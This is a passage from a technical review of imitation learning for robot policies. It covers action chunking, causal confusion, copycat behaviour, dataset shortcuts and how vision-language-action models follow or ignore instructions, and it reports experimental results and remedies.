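*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) changed the demonstrator instead of the policy. Its policies saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many the robot executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from Markovian experts (scripts or policies trained by reinforcement learning), executing one action at a time worked best.

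A person and a script differ in more than memory, so the researchers added memory to the script for one task, which was to attach a leg to a table. The new script followed a hidden plan, waited up to 16 steps before moving to the next stage, and sometimes repeated its alignment movements. An intermediate number of actions then worked best again. This is good evidence that the demonstrator's behaviour caused the change, although the additions also made the demonstrations more varied.

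The failures fit this explanation. With frequent observation, the arm repeatedly lined up the table leg without inserting it. In a kitchen task, it approached a light switch, suddenly turned towards a knob, and collided. Two frames were not enough to show how often the arm had already tried to align the leg or which task it had started. A robot that executes ten actions at a time chooses only once every ten steps, so it has fewer chances to switch plans or repeat a movement.

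Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly by adding demonstrations of the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason to execute several actions between observations, reducing it should make frequent observation work better. With 100 demonstrations from the Markovian script, executing four actions at a time was still best, so compounding error did matter when data were scarce. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 changed the best number of actions only slightly, whether or not the script had memory.

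They also used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert should take over. In each of three rounds, they marked where failed attempts had gone wrong and added 40 corrections by the scripted expert, starting from those points. This fixed many missed insertions. For the Markovian script, it slightly lowered the best number of actions. For the script with memory, the best number did not change noticeably, and the robot continued to stall and repeat movements. The corrections came from the same expert, so they contained the same hidden waits.

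The demonstrator's memory therefore mattered more than compounding error in this setting. However, the direct comparison covers only one task. Zeng and colleagues expect the result to extend to the other tasks but have not shown that it does.

Giving the policy a longer history had a much larger effect. With 16 or 20 frames of history, policies trained on 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task did best when they executed only one or two actions. The same pattern appeared in two real tasks, with 20 trials for each combination.

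| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions executed | 4 actions executed | 8 actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping one pill out of a bottle | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Sliding a paper slip into a small bag | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

With so few trials, the difference between the best results for two and eight frames could be due to chance. The reversal across each row is more convincing because it appears in both tasks. It also makes physical sense, since a robot has to stop tipping the bottle as soon as one pill falls out. With 12 frames, the best results dropped to 75% in both tasks, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that longer inputs require.

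### Why chunking also helped with a Markovian expert

These results seem to conflict with a tool-hanging experiment in which longer chunks helped even though the expert was deterministic and Markovian. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, accept that pauses and memory may add to the benefit of chunking in other cases.

One reason Zeng and colleagues suggest for the conflict is that Zhang and colleagues used only 50 or 100 demonstrations, which would make compounding error unusually important. This is plausible, because 100 demonstrations of the table-leg task also led to a preference for executing several actions. But the newer study's four simulated tasks did not include tool hanging, so the study does not show whether more data would remove the preference on that task.

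Zeng and colleagues also argue that deleting the tool-hanging expert's failures, about 30% of its attempts, made the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian. This can happen when an expert acts at random. Suppose a Markovian expert tosses a coin to choose between a slow and a fast way of lifting the mug, and an attempt fails if it exceeds a time limit. Late in the task, only the fast lifts succeed, so in the remaining demonstrations the choice depends on how much time has passed, which the image does not show.

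However, this explanation does not seem to fit a deterministic expert. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, deleting failed attempts changes how often each state appears but not the action recorded there. The demonstrations would become non-Markovian only if the state given to the policy left out something that affected the expert's action. The small amount of data is therefore the more convincing explanation, and it does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' stability theory for that setting.

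The amount of data may also explain why the two 2026 studies differ on how much memory matters. Lazzati and colleagues had only 50 demonstrations per task on Libero-90, so compounding error should matter more there, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more. The studies also disagree about longer histories. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies given the full history usually perform very poorly, and suggest this is because there are too many possible histories to generalise well from a small dataset. Zeng and colleagues had more data and, in several tasks, a network with separate image encoders for recent and older frames. Even so, a longer history gives a policy more cues that happen to predict the demonstrator's action without being the reason for it.

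## Why does a cloned policy rely on the wrong cues?

A cloned policy learns whatever predicts the demonstrator's actions in the recordings. A pedestrian in the road predicts braking because the pedestrian is the reason the driver brakes. Other cues, which researchers call *shortcuts*, predict braking only because they tend to accompany it. The cloning loss does not distinguish reasons from shortcuts, so a network may well learn a shortcut if it is easier to detect in the input.

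### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the first network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. It treats an effect of the driver's action as the cause, an error called *causal confusion*.

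Suppose the car records ten images a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The brake light in each image shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first image of each stop and the first image after it, or 2 images in 600, so its per-step error $\varepsilon$ is about 0.3%. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked, so a policy that starts with the light off never brakes.

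In the recordings, the driver's previous action affects both the light and the next action, since people who are braking usually keep braking for a while. Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*. When the learner drives, its own actions control the light, a change called policy-induced shift, so the light no longer carries information about what a driver would have seen.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks. Two were simple control problems, MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure. The other three were Atari games, where a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as those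 that couldn't, or never earned it. In Pong, seeing the previous action lowered both the held-out loss and the reward.

The researchers planted the cue in those tasks, but they also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which nobody planted one. A policy that saw the car's recent path scored better on held-out data than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). On the road, it averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the other policy. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the policy that saw the path also drove only about half as far as the other.

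### Finding the cause by experiment

Analysing the recordings more carefully does not generally solve the problem. A common statistical test checks whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the car's position and velocity are the true causes of the expert's action, but the previous state and action determine both exactly, so they add no further information. De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gave about the action. The two true causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the planted cue gave 0.65. Once the previous state and action were known, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would have ruled out the true causes along with the planted cue.

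One remedy is to train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, so that it contains a policy for every hypothesis about which inputs are causes. Either of two interventions can then identify the right subset: running the policies and comparing their total rewards, or asking the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, too many to try, so the method assumes that each input contributes separately to a subset's score. Every trial then provides information about all the inputs.

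In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. Trial runs also improved all three Atari policies. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, but it worked in MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions than DAgger. In Hopper, DAgger needed tens of thousands of questions to reach a similar reward.

The method needs inputs that are already separate, meaningful variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. A camera image doesn't provide such variables, so for the games they had to train another network to produce them. They tested the method only on cues they had added themselves.

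### Copying the last action

A policy can work out what the driver just did even without a dashboard light, because two consecutive images show whether the car is slowing down. It can then learn to repeat the driver's previous action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the input history reveals them. For example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step of this recording correctly except the one where the driver pulls away, but when the policy controls the car, it never pulls away.

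Researchers tested whether cloned policies copy previous actions by cloning experts that controlled six simulated bodies. The policies saw joint positions but not velocities, so they needed at least two frames to tell how the body was moving. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six bodies, and in Hopper the prediction error was one-eighth as large. Some clones of an expert controlling a running figure never started to move.

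Even so, two-frame policies did better than one-frame policies in five of the six bodies. A longer history adds information that the current observation lacks, but it also adds shortcuts, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger.

Wen and colleagues' remedy adds a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. Training then removes the information that makes this possible, except for what the next action also contains. Combined with a general penalty on how much information the policy retains, this raised the reward in Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. It did not significantly improve performance when the input was images.

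Newer policies may have the opposite fault, relying too little on their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a similar predictability test. Policies trained on squared error depended on their previous actions more than the demonstrators did, as in the copycat problem, but diffusion policies depended on them much less. Training long-history diffusion policies to output past actions as well as future ones roughly tripled their success. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that some long-history policies trained this way still did badly.

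Long histories also cause problems on real robots. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Every policy was a diffusion policy that predicted 50 actions at a time. The figures are success rates.

| Task | Current images only | Regular sample of past images | Key moments only |
|---|---|---|---|
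| Drawer search | 11% | 0% | 33% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 65% |
| Swapping mugs | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 7% | 21% | 56% |

In the marshmallow task, the policy with the regular sample sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and opened it. It was replaying the order of events in the demonstrations instead of responding to what it saw. Sobol Mark and colleagues, like Lazzati and colleagues, attribute the problem to the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with their length. A robot that misses a few grasps soon has a history unlike any in the demonstrations.

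The BPP method uses a vision-language model to pick out key moments, such as a handful landing in the bowl. Two attempts with different fumbles then look the same to the policy. In the mug task, the policy with the regular sample caught up once it had enough demonstrations. This fits Zeng and colleagues' good results with longer histories when they had more data.

Predicting further ahead also made the policy rely less on the shortcut of repeating its last action. In a simulated task of typing a password on buttons, Sobol Mark and colleagues tested how accurately they could estimate the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features. When the policy predicted 10 actions, the error was 7.2 times as high on the robot's own attempts as on expert recordings, but when it predicted 50, the error was only 2.9 times as high. This is likely because repeating the last action is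 a good guess for the next step but a poor one for a much later step.

### When the recordings leave out the reason

In these cases the input contained the reason for the action. But sometimes the demonstrator acts on information that nobody recorded. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can see this information when deployed but not in the recorded demonstrations.

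Suppose the teleoperator puts clean mugs on the shelf and dirty ones in the sink. The recordings show that 70% of mugs went to the shelf, but not which ones were clean. The robot can detect dirt with a sensor, so it only needs to learn which mugs go where. If the share of clean mugs is the same in use as it was during recording, the robot can measure that share. If 70% are clean, putting clean mugs on the shelf matches the recordings, whereas putting dirty ones there would send only 30% of mugs to the shelf.

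If the share of clean mugs may have changed, the recordings no longer show which rule is correct. They could come from a kitchen with 70% clean mugs and the correct rule, or from one with 30% clean mugs and the reversed rule. More recordings would not help, because both explanations predict the same data. A robot that picks the reversed rule puts every mug in the wrong place.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise whenever the hidden information does not affect how actions change the state and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. If dirty mugs moved differently in the gripper, the recordings would contain evidence of which mugs were dirty. They also prove that the hidden information does no harm if it does not affect the reward, provided every situation met in use could also have occurred during recording. Any policy that reproduces the demonstrator's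 overall frequencies of states and actions then earns the same reward. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation system, using 100 expert runs from which they had removed the users' traits. When the users in training and deployment came from the same population, the imitator reached the best possible score. Its score fell as the populations became more different. When one population was the mirror image of the other, the policy was catastrophic, although it had matched the expert by the imitator's own measure. A learner that also receives rewards during deployment can find out which rule is right, and the researchers give an algorithm for this case that provably converges to an optimal policy.

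### Camera angles that reveal the task

The way people assemble large robot datasets creates shortcuts. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, contains over a million recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. A policy can therefore often use the background to identify the laboratory and predict which tasks are likely.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, measured this in 27 of its sub-datasets. They used pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each recording into a vector of length 1. For a sub-dataset $D$, they define

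$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{f,f'\sim D}\left[e^{-t\lVert f-f'\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are the vectors of two randomly chosen recordings and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The measure is 1 if all the images are identical and grows as they spread out. Separation between sub-datasets uses the same formula, with $f$ and $f'$ from different sub-datasets. The robot data were far less diverse than common image datasets. Even DROID, a sub-dataset collected with variety in mind, was several orders of magnitude lower. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap, whereas the image datasets mixed.

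To connect this with shortcuts, Xing and colleagues consider two equally large sub-datasets that share no object positions $u$ and no camera viewpoints $v$. Within each, position and viewpoint are independent. The mutual information $I(u,v)$, which is how much the viewpoint reveals about the position, is then a fixed share of the total variation:

$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

$H$ is entropy in bits, and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of position and viewpoint within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the share is 1. If each has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, $C = 8$ and the share is one third.

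The formula is weaker support for diversity than it seems. The mutual information is one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an image came from, and only the total variation has grown. Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information, which falls to zero if both contain the same positions and viewpoints equally often.

The evidence for diversity is mainly experimental. Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on pairs of simulated sub-datasets and then swapped the viewpoints. More diversity within the sub-datasets, or less distance between them, generally made the policies rely less on the viewpoint and succeed more often. But more diversity hurt when each task had its own viewpoint. Increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 in this way reduced one policy's success after the swap to zero, because each new viewpoint indicated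 which task to perform.

The same shortcut appeared on a real arm with two cameras. $\pi_0$ was fine-tuned on recordings in which each camera was always paired with one object, then tested with the pairing reversed.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut use (0 to 1) | Success with pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Each camera with its own object | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object seen by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
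| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked best, although it never appeared in the test, because with it the viewpoint no longer determined the task in the training data. Generating the missing views needs no new demonstrations, so it suits existing datasets. Another option, digitally swapping objects between scenes, reduced shortcut use from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm. Xing and colleagues have not tried either augmentation on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

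Whether a policy uses the shortcut also depends on the vision-language model it is built on. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint. SmolVLA, a small model, did not use the shortcut, but versions of it built on other vision-language models did. The vision-language model with the best general benchmark scores produced a policy that used the shortcut often. Gerigk and colleagues' remedy resembles Wen and colleagues' adversary. They train a classifier to identify the task from the visual features while changing those features to make this harder. This often eliminated the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots.

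### The white background behind the books

A policy can also learn to choose between strategies based on a shortcut instead of the actual reason for the choice. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a robot that has to take a book from a shelf. The robot should pull the book out vertically if another book lies on top of it, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained both strategies equally often, but horizontal pulls were more common against a white background and vertical pulls against a background of another colour.

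In tests with a white background, the policy succeeded in 44% of trials. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. Every demonstration was correct and the policy had learned both movements, but it had partly learned the wrong rule for choosing between them.

CUPID, which scores demonstrations by their influence on the robot's successes and failures, raised success to 84%. It mostly removed horizontal pulls in front of white, which weakened the link between colour and strategy. Demo-SCORE, which identifies states typical of failed attempts, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The book was present when the robot failed, but it was the feature the policy should have used. As with the recycling bin, methods that favour consistent demonstrations hardly helped, because they favoured the less varied horizontal pulls.

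CUPID needed attempts in which the shortcut led to failure and a dataset with enough counterexamples to keep, but it did not need anyone to point out the background colour. If every horizontal pull had been in front of white and every vertical pull in front of the other colour, no selection of demonstrations could have separated pull direction from background colour.

### Why held-out error misses shortcuts

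Held-out demonstrations come from the same people, rooms and cameras as the training data, so a shortcut that works on the training data also works on them. If the background colour always matched the strategy, a policy relying on the colour would have the same error on every held-out recording as one relying on the stacked book. More held-out data would measure that error more precisely but would not show which cue the policy used.

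When the match is imperfect, a policy that uses the shortcut can have the lower held-out error. The brake-light rule is wrong in 0.3% of images. If a network that looks for pedestrians misjudges 2%, a developer who chose by held-out error would pick the brake-light policy, which never brakes. In Wen and colleagues' Hopper experiment, the ordinary clone's held-out error was about a tenth of that of a version trained only with the adversary, but the clone earned less than half the reward. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a milder case, in which prediction error kept falling as the history grew from one frame to ten, but success was highest with five.

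Training a policy to represent the right information may not help if the training data contain only expert behaviour. In the password task, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained the network to report how many buttons the robot had pressed, which was the information it needed. Its accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings. But on the robot's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned a way to count that worked only on histories like the expert's.

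A test can expose a shortcut if it changes the cue and leaves the reason alone. This does not always require running the robot. Gerigk and colleagues give the policy an image from one task's viewpoint with the other task's instruction and record the internal representation $h$ from which it produces its actions. They then calculate

$$m = \frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

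where $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average representation for the instructed task under its usual viewpoint, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the task that usually goes with the viewpoint shown. A positive $m$ means that the policy is closer to following the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, the ranking by $m$ agreed closely with the ranking by how often the policy attempted the wrong task (a rank correlation of 0.83).

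Developers can vary a cue only if they already suspect that the policy relies on it. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment take shortcuts, but could not determine which cues those policies use.

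## How do biased instructions distort what a policy learns from language?

When the scene alone identifies the task, a policy can predict the demonstrator's actions without the instruction, and it may then ignore a new instruction. A policy can also use the instruction as a shortcut, repeating a memorised motion even when the object has moved. Both faults come from the way people collect instructions.

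### How instructions become predictable

Robot operators usually set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image containing a cabinet is then almost always paired with the instruction "open the cabinet". *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) similarly criticises LIBERO, a widely used family of simulated tasks, because it mostly assigns one task to each arrangement of objects, although the objects would allow several.

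The wording of instructions is also repetitive. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) found that the 3.7 million instruction entries in the RT-1 dataset contain 577 different commands, made from 49 words. Fewer than 1% of the commands in the datasets they studied contain a negation. To fit such data, a policy only has to recognise which of a few hundred sentences it has received, and one distinctive word may be enough. The study did not test how much this harms policies.

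Some recordings have no instructions, so developers add them afterwards to match what the robot did. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to label recordings of mobile robots this way. Human judges found about 60% of the labels correct. A typical error was describing a robot as following a path it had left. Even a correct label describes only the route the robot took, so the data don't show what it should have done at the same spot under a different instruction.

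### How much the instruction can improve the fit

The cloning loss rewards a policy for using the instruction only if this improves its predictions. With unlimited data, the lowest average loss per step is $H(a \mid o)$ for a policy that sees only the observation $o$, and $H(a \mid o, \ell)$ for one that also receives the instruction $\ell$. Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the action $a$. The difference between the two is the mutual information between action and instruction, which is the same whichever of them one starts from:

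$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o,\ell) = I(a;\ell \mid o) = H(\ell \mid o) - H(\ell \mid o,a) \le H(\ell \mid o)$$

The last step holds because $H(\ell \mid o,a)$ cannot be negative. The instruction can therefore lower the loss by at most $H(\ell \mid o)$, the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known.

| Instructions recorded in the scene | $H(\ell \mid o)$ in bits | Largest possible drop in the loss per step |
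|---|---|---|
| Always the same one | 0 | 0 |
| Two, split 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Two, split evenly | 1 | 0.69 |
| Ten, equally often | 3.32 | 2.30 |

The last column is smaller because the cloning loss uses natural logarithms, so one bit is worth 0.69.

The limit also tends to fall as a demonstration proceeds. Once the arm is halfway to the mug, the image shows which task is under way, and a policy can continue correctly without the instruction. In a 200-step task, the instruction may be useful only for the first few dozen steps.

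When the limit is zero, a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the recordings as well as one that follows it, as with other shortcuts. This does not force the policy to ignore language.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated this entropy for LIBERO in *RoboFollow*, using task labels in place of instructions. It averages 0.88 bits across LIBERO's four main suites, and nearly all of that comes from LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks share a scene.

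### Policies that hardly need the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions and compared it with an ordinary version. On 24 simulated household tasks, the VLA trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the ordinary one in 47.8%. On the three LIBERO suites where the scene identifies the task, the version without instructions succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of attempts. On LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded in only 9.8%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks, while the ordinary version succeeded in 97.4%.

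These results show that the data allow a policy to do without language, but not that ordinary policies do so. Testing this requires giving a trained policy a *counterfactual instruction*, which asks for a different but feasible task in a familiar scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such tasks, and tests three VLAs that succeed in 94% to 97% of the original LIBERO tasks.

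| Policy | Original tasks with no instruction: success | New instruction: touched the named object | New instruction: completed the new task | New instruction: completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT carried on with the old task in most attempts, whatever the instruction. Removing the instruction is a poor test by itself of whether a policy depends on language. $\pi_0$ rarely succeeded with no instruction, but it often completed the old task when told to do something else. An empty instruction is unfamiliar, so a policy can fail on it even if it doesn't understand the usual ones.

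Fang and colleagues then removed the object that the old task required and gave the same new instructions. Across 15 tasks, the three policies touched the named object in 64.4% of attempts on average, up from 39.0%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore already do some of the new tasks, but the presence of the old object interfered. Part of the gain may come from having fewer objects to confuse.

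### Words that trigger memorised motions

Other failures occur because the policy does respond to the words. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test with two objects, one above the other. In training, the instruction to take the red object was always paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was on top. The figures show how often each policy grasped the correct object, so guessing would give 50%.

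| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A policy that ignored colour words would be right about half the time. GR00T-N1.6 was right in only 5% of attempts, so the words clearly controlled the arm. The policy had learned to move down when the instruction contained "red", regardless of where the red object was. Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object whatever the instruction, which is closer to the failures on LIBERO-CF.

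Such a policy can still use its camera. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on 381 altered tasks. In 69% of attempts it performed a task from its training data or a mixture of two, and in only 4% did its movements make no sense. When the researchers swapped two objects, the arm often went to the old location and picked up whatever was there. If they also moved that object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the policy was using vision to guide the movement but not to choose the target.

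Chen and colleagues explain this with the reverse of the entropy argument. In LIBERO, the instruction almost always identifies the task, and the demonstrations of each task follow nearly the same path. A policy can therefore fit the demonstrations by looking up a path for each instruction and adjusting it slightly to the image.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found both kinds of shortcut among six VLAs. A policy that returns to the old place after its target has moved could be following either the scene or the words. To tell which, the researchers also named a different object in an otherwise familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the location used in the scene's original task. $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-FAST and usually $\pi_{0.5}$ went to where the newly named object had been during training, even if it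 was no longer there.

An instruction can affect the actions of $\pi_{0.5}$ by two routes. In one, the parts of the network that process the image receive the object's name and pass on the object's location. The other route leads directly from the words to the actions. In 200 attempts with a moved target, the unaltered policy reached it 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy had located the object in some cases, but the direct route often overrode that information.

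With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached its target in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes. Objects in those scenes are still in their remembered places, so training does not favor either route.

Gerigk and colleagues report something similar about visual shortcuts. After training that made their policies more robust, the visual features still contained the misleading cue, but language had more influence on the actions. A policy can become more robust without losing the information behind a shortcut, as long as other information determines its actions.

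### Adding the missing choices

The most direct remedy is to add recordings in which the instruction matters. CAST (Glossop and colleagues) creates them from existing demonstrations. It first divides each recording into short pieces and labels each piece with a simple command, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on the robot's movements. At the points between these pieces, a vision-language model suggests something else the robot could have done. If the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, the model might suggest going to the door on the left. A small policy trained only on the simple commands then generates the matching actions.

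Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the information that language gives about the action:

$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \ge H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid \ell,o)$$

where $c$ is the simple command. Suppose the recordings contain only right turns at a certain junction. Then $H(c \mid o)$ is zero. If CAST adds left turns and straight runs equally often, it rises to 1.58 bits, and if each full instruction implies one command, the second term is zero. Language is then worth at least 1.58 bits at that junction.

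Human judges considered about 70% of the new labels correct. In 27 navigation tasks on a real robot, Glossop and colleagues report a 27% improvement over a VLA trained on the same recordings without the added choices. Success doubled in tasks where a robot arm had to pick the right object from several. When only one object was plausible, the two versions did about equally well, as expected from the entropy argument.

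CAST generates new actions but no new images, so the policy never sees the situations those actions lead to and remains exposed to policy-induced shift. When a person walked in front of the robot, success fell from 63% to about 40%, often because the robot did not return to its task after avoiding the person. Glossop and colleagues suggest the missing images and the robot's slow reactions as possible causes.

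CAST keeps the scene fixed and varies the instruction, which works against the scene shortcut. Chen and colleagues instead keep the instruction fixed and vary the scene so that the old motion no longer works. In simulation, they mirror the scene and the recorded path, replay the mirrored path, and keep the attempts that succeed. They also train on each original together with its counterpart. This raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 36% to 59% after two objects had swapped places.

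The scenes have to look clearly different. For one group of tasks, the researchers first mirrored the scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy received contradictory actions for scenes it could hardly distinguish.

On a real arm, a policy trained on demonstrations from one layout reached objects in new positions in 3 of 40 trials. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30, and training on matched pairs raised it to 35. Each dataset had 400 demonstrations, so the gains came from changing how the demonstrations were collected.

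Improvements are largely limited to the distinctions that the new data contain. In one LIBERO suite, every instruction involves picking up a bowl. After the additional training, the policy usually stopped carrying the bowl to the old destination when the instruction named a new one. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object. Improvements can also depend on how many new tasks are trained at once. Hou and Zhao found that added demonstrations raised success from 0% to 90% when they trained on a single new task, but only to 28% when they trained on many together.

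### Separating vision from language during training

Several methods try to get more out of the existing recordings by splitting the policy with Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid o,\ell) = \frac{p(a \mid o)\;p(\ell \mid a,o)}{p(\ell \mid o)}$$

The first factor, $p(a \mid o)$, describes what people usually do in this scene. The second, $p(\ell \mid a,o)$, measures how well an action fits the instruction. Suppose the demonstrators reached for the mug in 90% of recordings and for the bowl in 10%, and the instruction names the bowl. If that instruction has probability 0.99 given a reach for the bowl and 0.01 given a reach for the mug, the policy should reach for the bowl with probability 0.92. If the second factor is the same for both actions, the probability stays at 0.10 and the instruction has no effect.

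In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train the two factors one after the other. For grasping, an existing model proposes many grasps from the image alone, and a second component learns to choose among them according to the instruction. Because the second component doesn't need to learn how to move, it can stay small and keep more of the vision-language model's existing knowledge.

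LangForce trains both parts together and adds a reward for the quantity

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o,\ell)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(\ell \mid a,o) - \log p(\ell \mid o)$$

This quantity is high when the action reveals something about the instruction that the scene does not. The model has 64 extra input positions that collect information for the actions. Each position can use only earlier input, so placing them before the instruction gives a vision-only policy, and placing them after it gives the full policy, which also uses the instruction.

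On a simulated benchmark that looks different from the training data, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra positions alone accounted for 2.3 points of the gain. In a real test with four vegetables in one scene, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. But when each scene in the data has only one instruction, the true value of the rewarded quantity averages zero, so the method cannot make up for a lack of scenes with more than one instruction. Lian and colleagues call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental long-term solution.

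*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to how training begins. In many VLAs, a pretrained vision-language model passes its features to an *action expert*, a separate module that generates the movements and starts from random parameters. A demonstration contains hundreds of images and actions but only one instruction, so the new module first learns to rely on the image. The corrections it sends back can then damage the pretrained model's language abilities.

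APT therefore pretrains the action expert on images and actions alone, while the vision-language model stays fixed. It then adds layers that receive the instruction and trains everything together. The policy from the first stage ignores language, but if the pretraining data contain many different tasks, it learns a range of possible movements. It can later use the instruction to choose among them.

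In simulated pick-and-place tasks, this first stage raised the success rate with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%. In real-robot tests with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 16.

The evidence from LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, is less clear. One of its tests moves the objects, and another changes which object the instruction names. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison between APT and $\pi_{0.5}$. The table gives average success on the three suites that both studies cover.

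| Policy | Moved objects, APT study | Moved objects, repeat | New instruction, APT study | New instruction, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 25% | 32% | 1% | 30% |
| LangForce | 8% | not tested | 23% | not tested |
| APT | 32% | 19% | 33% | 31% |

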